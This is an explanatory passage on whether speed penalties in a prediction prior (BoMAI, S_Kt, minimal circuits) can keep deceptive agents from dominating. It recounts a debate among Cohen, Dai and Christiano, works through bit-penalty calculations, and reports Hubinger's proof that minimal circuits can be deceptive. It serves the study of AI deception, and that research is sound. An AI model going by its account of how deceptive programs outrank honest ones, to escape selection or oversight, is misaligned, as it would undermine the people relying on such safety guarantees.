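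Cohen explained that his hypotheses were separate Turing machines, so none of them could pass new code to a shared universal machine. Dai suggested that an agent's program could have the most important parts of the prediction algorithm built in. Christiano added that building in the innermost part of a single loop would save almost all the time. Cohen replied that building in more parts makes the program longer, and that a program containing the whole algorithm plus a plan for betrayal is longer than the algorithm alone. He asked for an example in which an agent with only some parts built in would win. Christiano didn't give one and moved on to a more basic problem with the prior.

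Suppose the algorithm alone takes 2,000 bits and a million steps per episode, and a program containing an agent that could invent the algorithm takes 1,900 bits. The agent needs another 10,000 steps to plan. If β is 0.999, each step adds about 0.0014 bits to a program's penalty. Suppose also that an interpreter makes the algorithm a thousand times slower, but 99.9 per cent of the algorithm's steps are in one loop. Making that loop a built-in operation then reduces the slowdown to about a factor of two. The table ignores the length of the loop, and a negative number means the algorithm alone ranks higher.

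| How the agent runs the algorithm | Steps per episode | Agent's lead with β = 0.999 | Agent's lead under S_Kt |
|---|---|---|---|
| At full speed | 1.01 million | 86 bits | 100 bits |
| With the main loop built in | 2 million | −1,343 bits | 99 bits |
| Through an interpreter | 1 billion | −1.4 million bits | 90 bits |

With the steep penalty, running at full speed decides which program ranks first, and even a twofold slowdown keeps the agent out of first place. Christiano's built-in loop would not change that. Under S_Kt, the agent ranks first on all three rows, because a thousandfold slowdown adds a penalty of only 10 bits. Cohen's reply that generality slows programs down therefore helps only if the penalty is also steep.

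The more basic problem was that β penalized the steps a Turing machine took during an episode, but not the steps needed to generate its description. If an honest simulation of physics takes 10^15 steps per episode and β is 0.999, the penalty is about 1.4 trillion bits. But a short program could run the simulation in advance and write out a Turing machine with a table of the predictions for the first N episodes. This adds only the few bits needed to specify N and avoids nearly all the penalty. Christiano concluded that the time penalty would have no real effect until N was unimaginably large. Cohen conceded the point and put the chance that agents would dominate the prior at about one in five.

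Dai was also concerned that the β penalty for a given step limit applies only once, while evidence for a more accurate model accumulates with every episode. However steep the penalty, BoMAI would then move towards slower, more accurate models. Cohen answered that speed doesn't have to outweigh accuracy. When an honest model and a deceptive one are equally accurate, speed only has to outweigh simplicity on some reference machine.

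The discussion of full-speed execution ended without agreement, and Cohen changed the prior twice afterwards. In May 2019, he replaced description length with the number of states in the Turing machine, in response to Christiano. The version published in 2020 uses another prior, and its safety argument depends on an assumption about how much memory different models of the world need. Cohen and colleagues offer some empirical evidence for this assumption.

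### What a guarantee would require

Suppose that a program a contains a deceptive agent and that an honest program h has made the same predictions so far. Write |a| and |h| for their lengths, and P(a) and P(h) for their time penalties in bits. The honest program ranks higher only if

P(a) − P(h) > |h| − |a|.

A speed penalty gives assurance only if every program like a that fits the data has an honest rival that satisfies this condition. Proving this would require an upper bound on the right-hand side, which is the number of bits the agent saves by inventing its algorithm instead of storing it.

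The proof would also need a lower limit on the agent's extra running time. It would have to show that no program on the machine can run newly written code at nearly full speed, whether through a special instruction, a built-in loop or a bug. The usual theorems about efficient machines can't show this because they only put an upper limit on how much simulation slows a program down. If the agent can run new code at full speed, the only extra time left to penalise is its planning time. The penalty would also have to count all computation, including any done in advance.

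For circuits, an obvious strategy is to show how to remove the agent and leave a smaller circuit that does the same job. But the agent's circuit may be so scrambled that nobody can tell what its parts do. *Open question* explains that no efficient procedure could then turn it into a smaller circuit that still solves the problem. A smaller honest circuit might exist, but a proof would have to show that it does without an efficient way of constructing it.

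A guarantee about the selected program may also not extend to other programs that it finds and runs. Hubinger argued in 2019 that the fastest way to search for an algorithm tends to find one that is easy to specify, rather than the one that runs fastest, which restores the bias towards simplicity. He proved that if the smallest circuit for a range of tasks works by searching for a good policy and then running it, and the search finds a deceptive policy on one of those tasks, then there is a single combined task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

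One objection was that the smallest circuit wouldn't need to search, because it could have good policies built in. Hubinger replied that with enough different tasks, storing a solution to each would take more gates than learning them. In 2024, he wrote that he had once thought a prior based on circuits might rule out deceptive models, but no longer believed it would.
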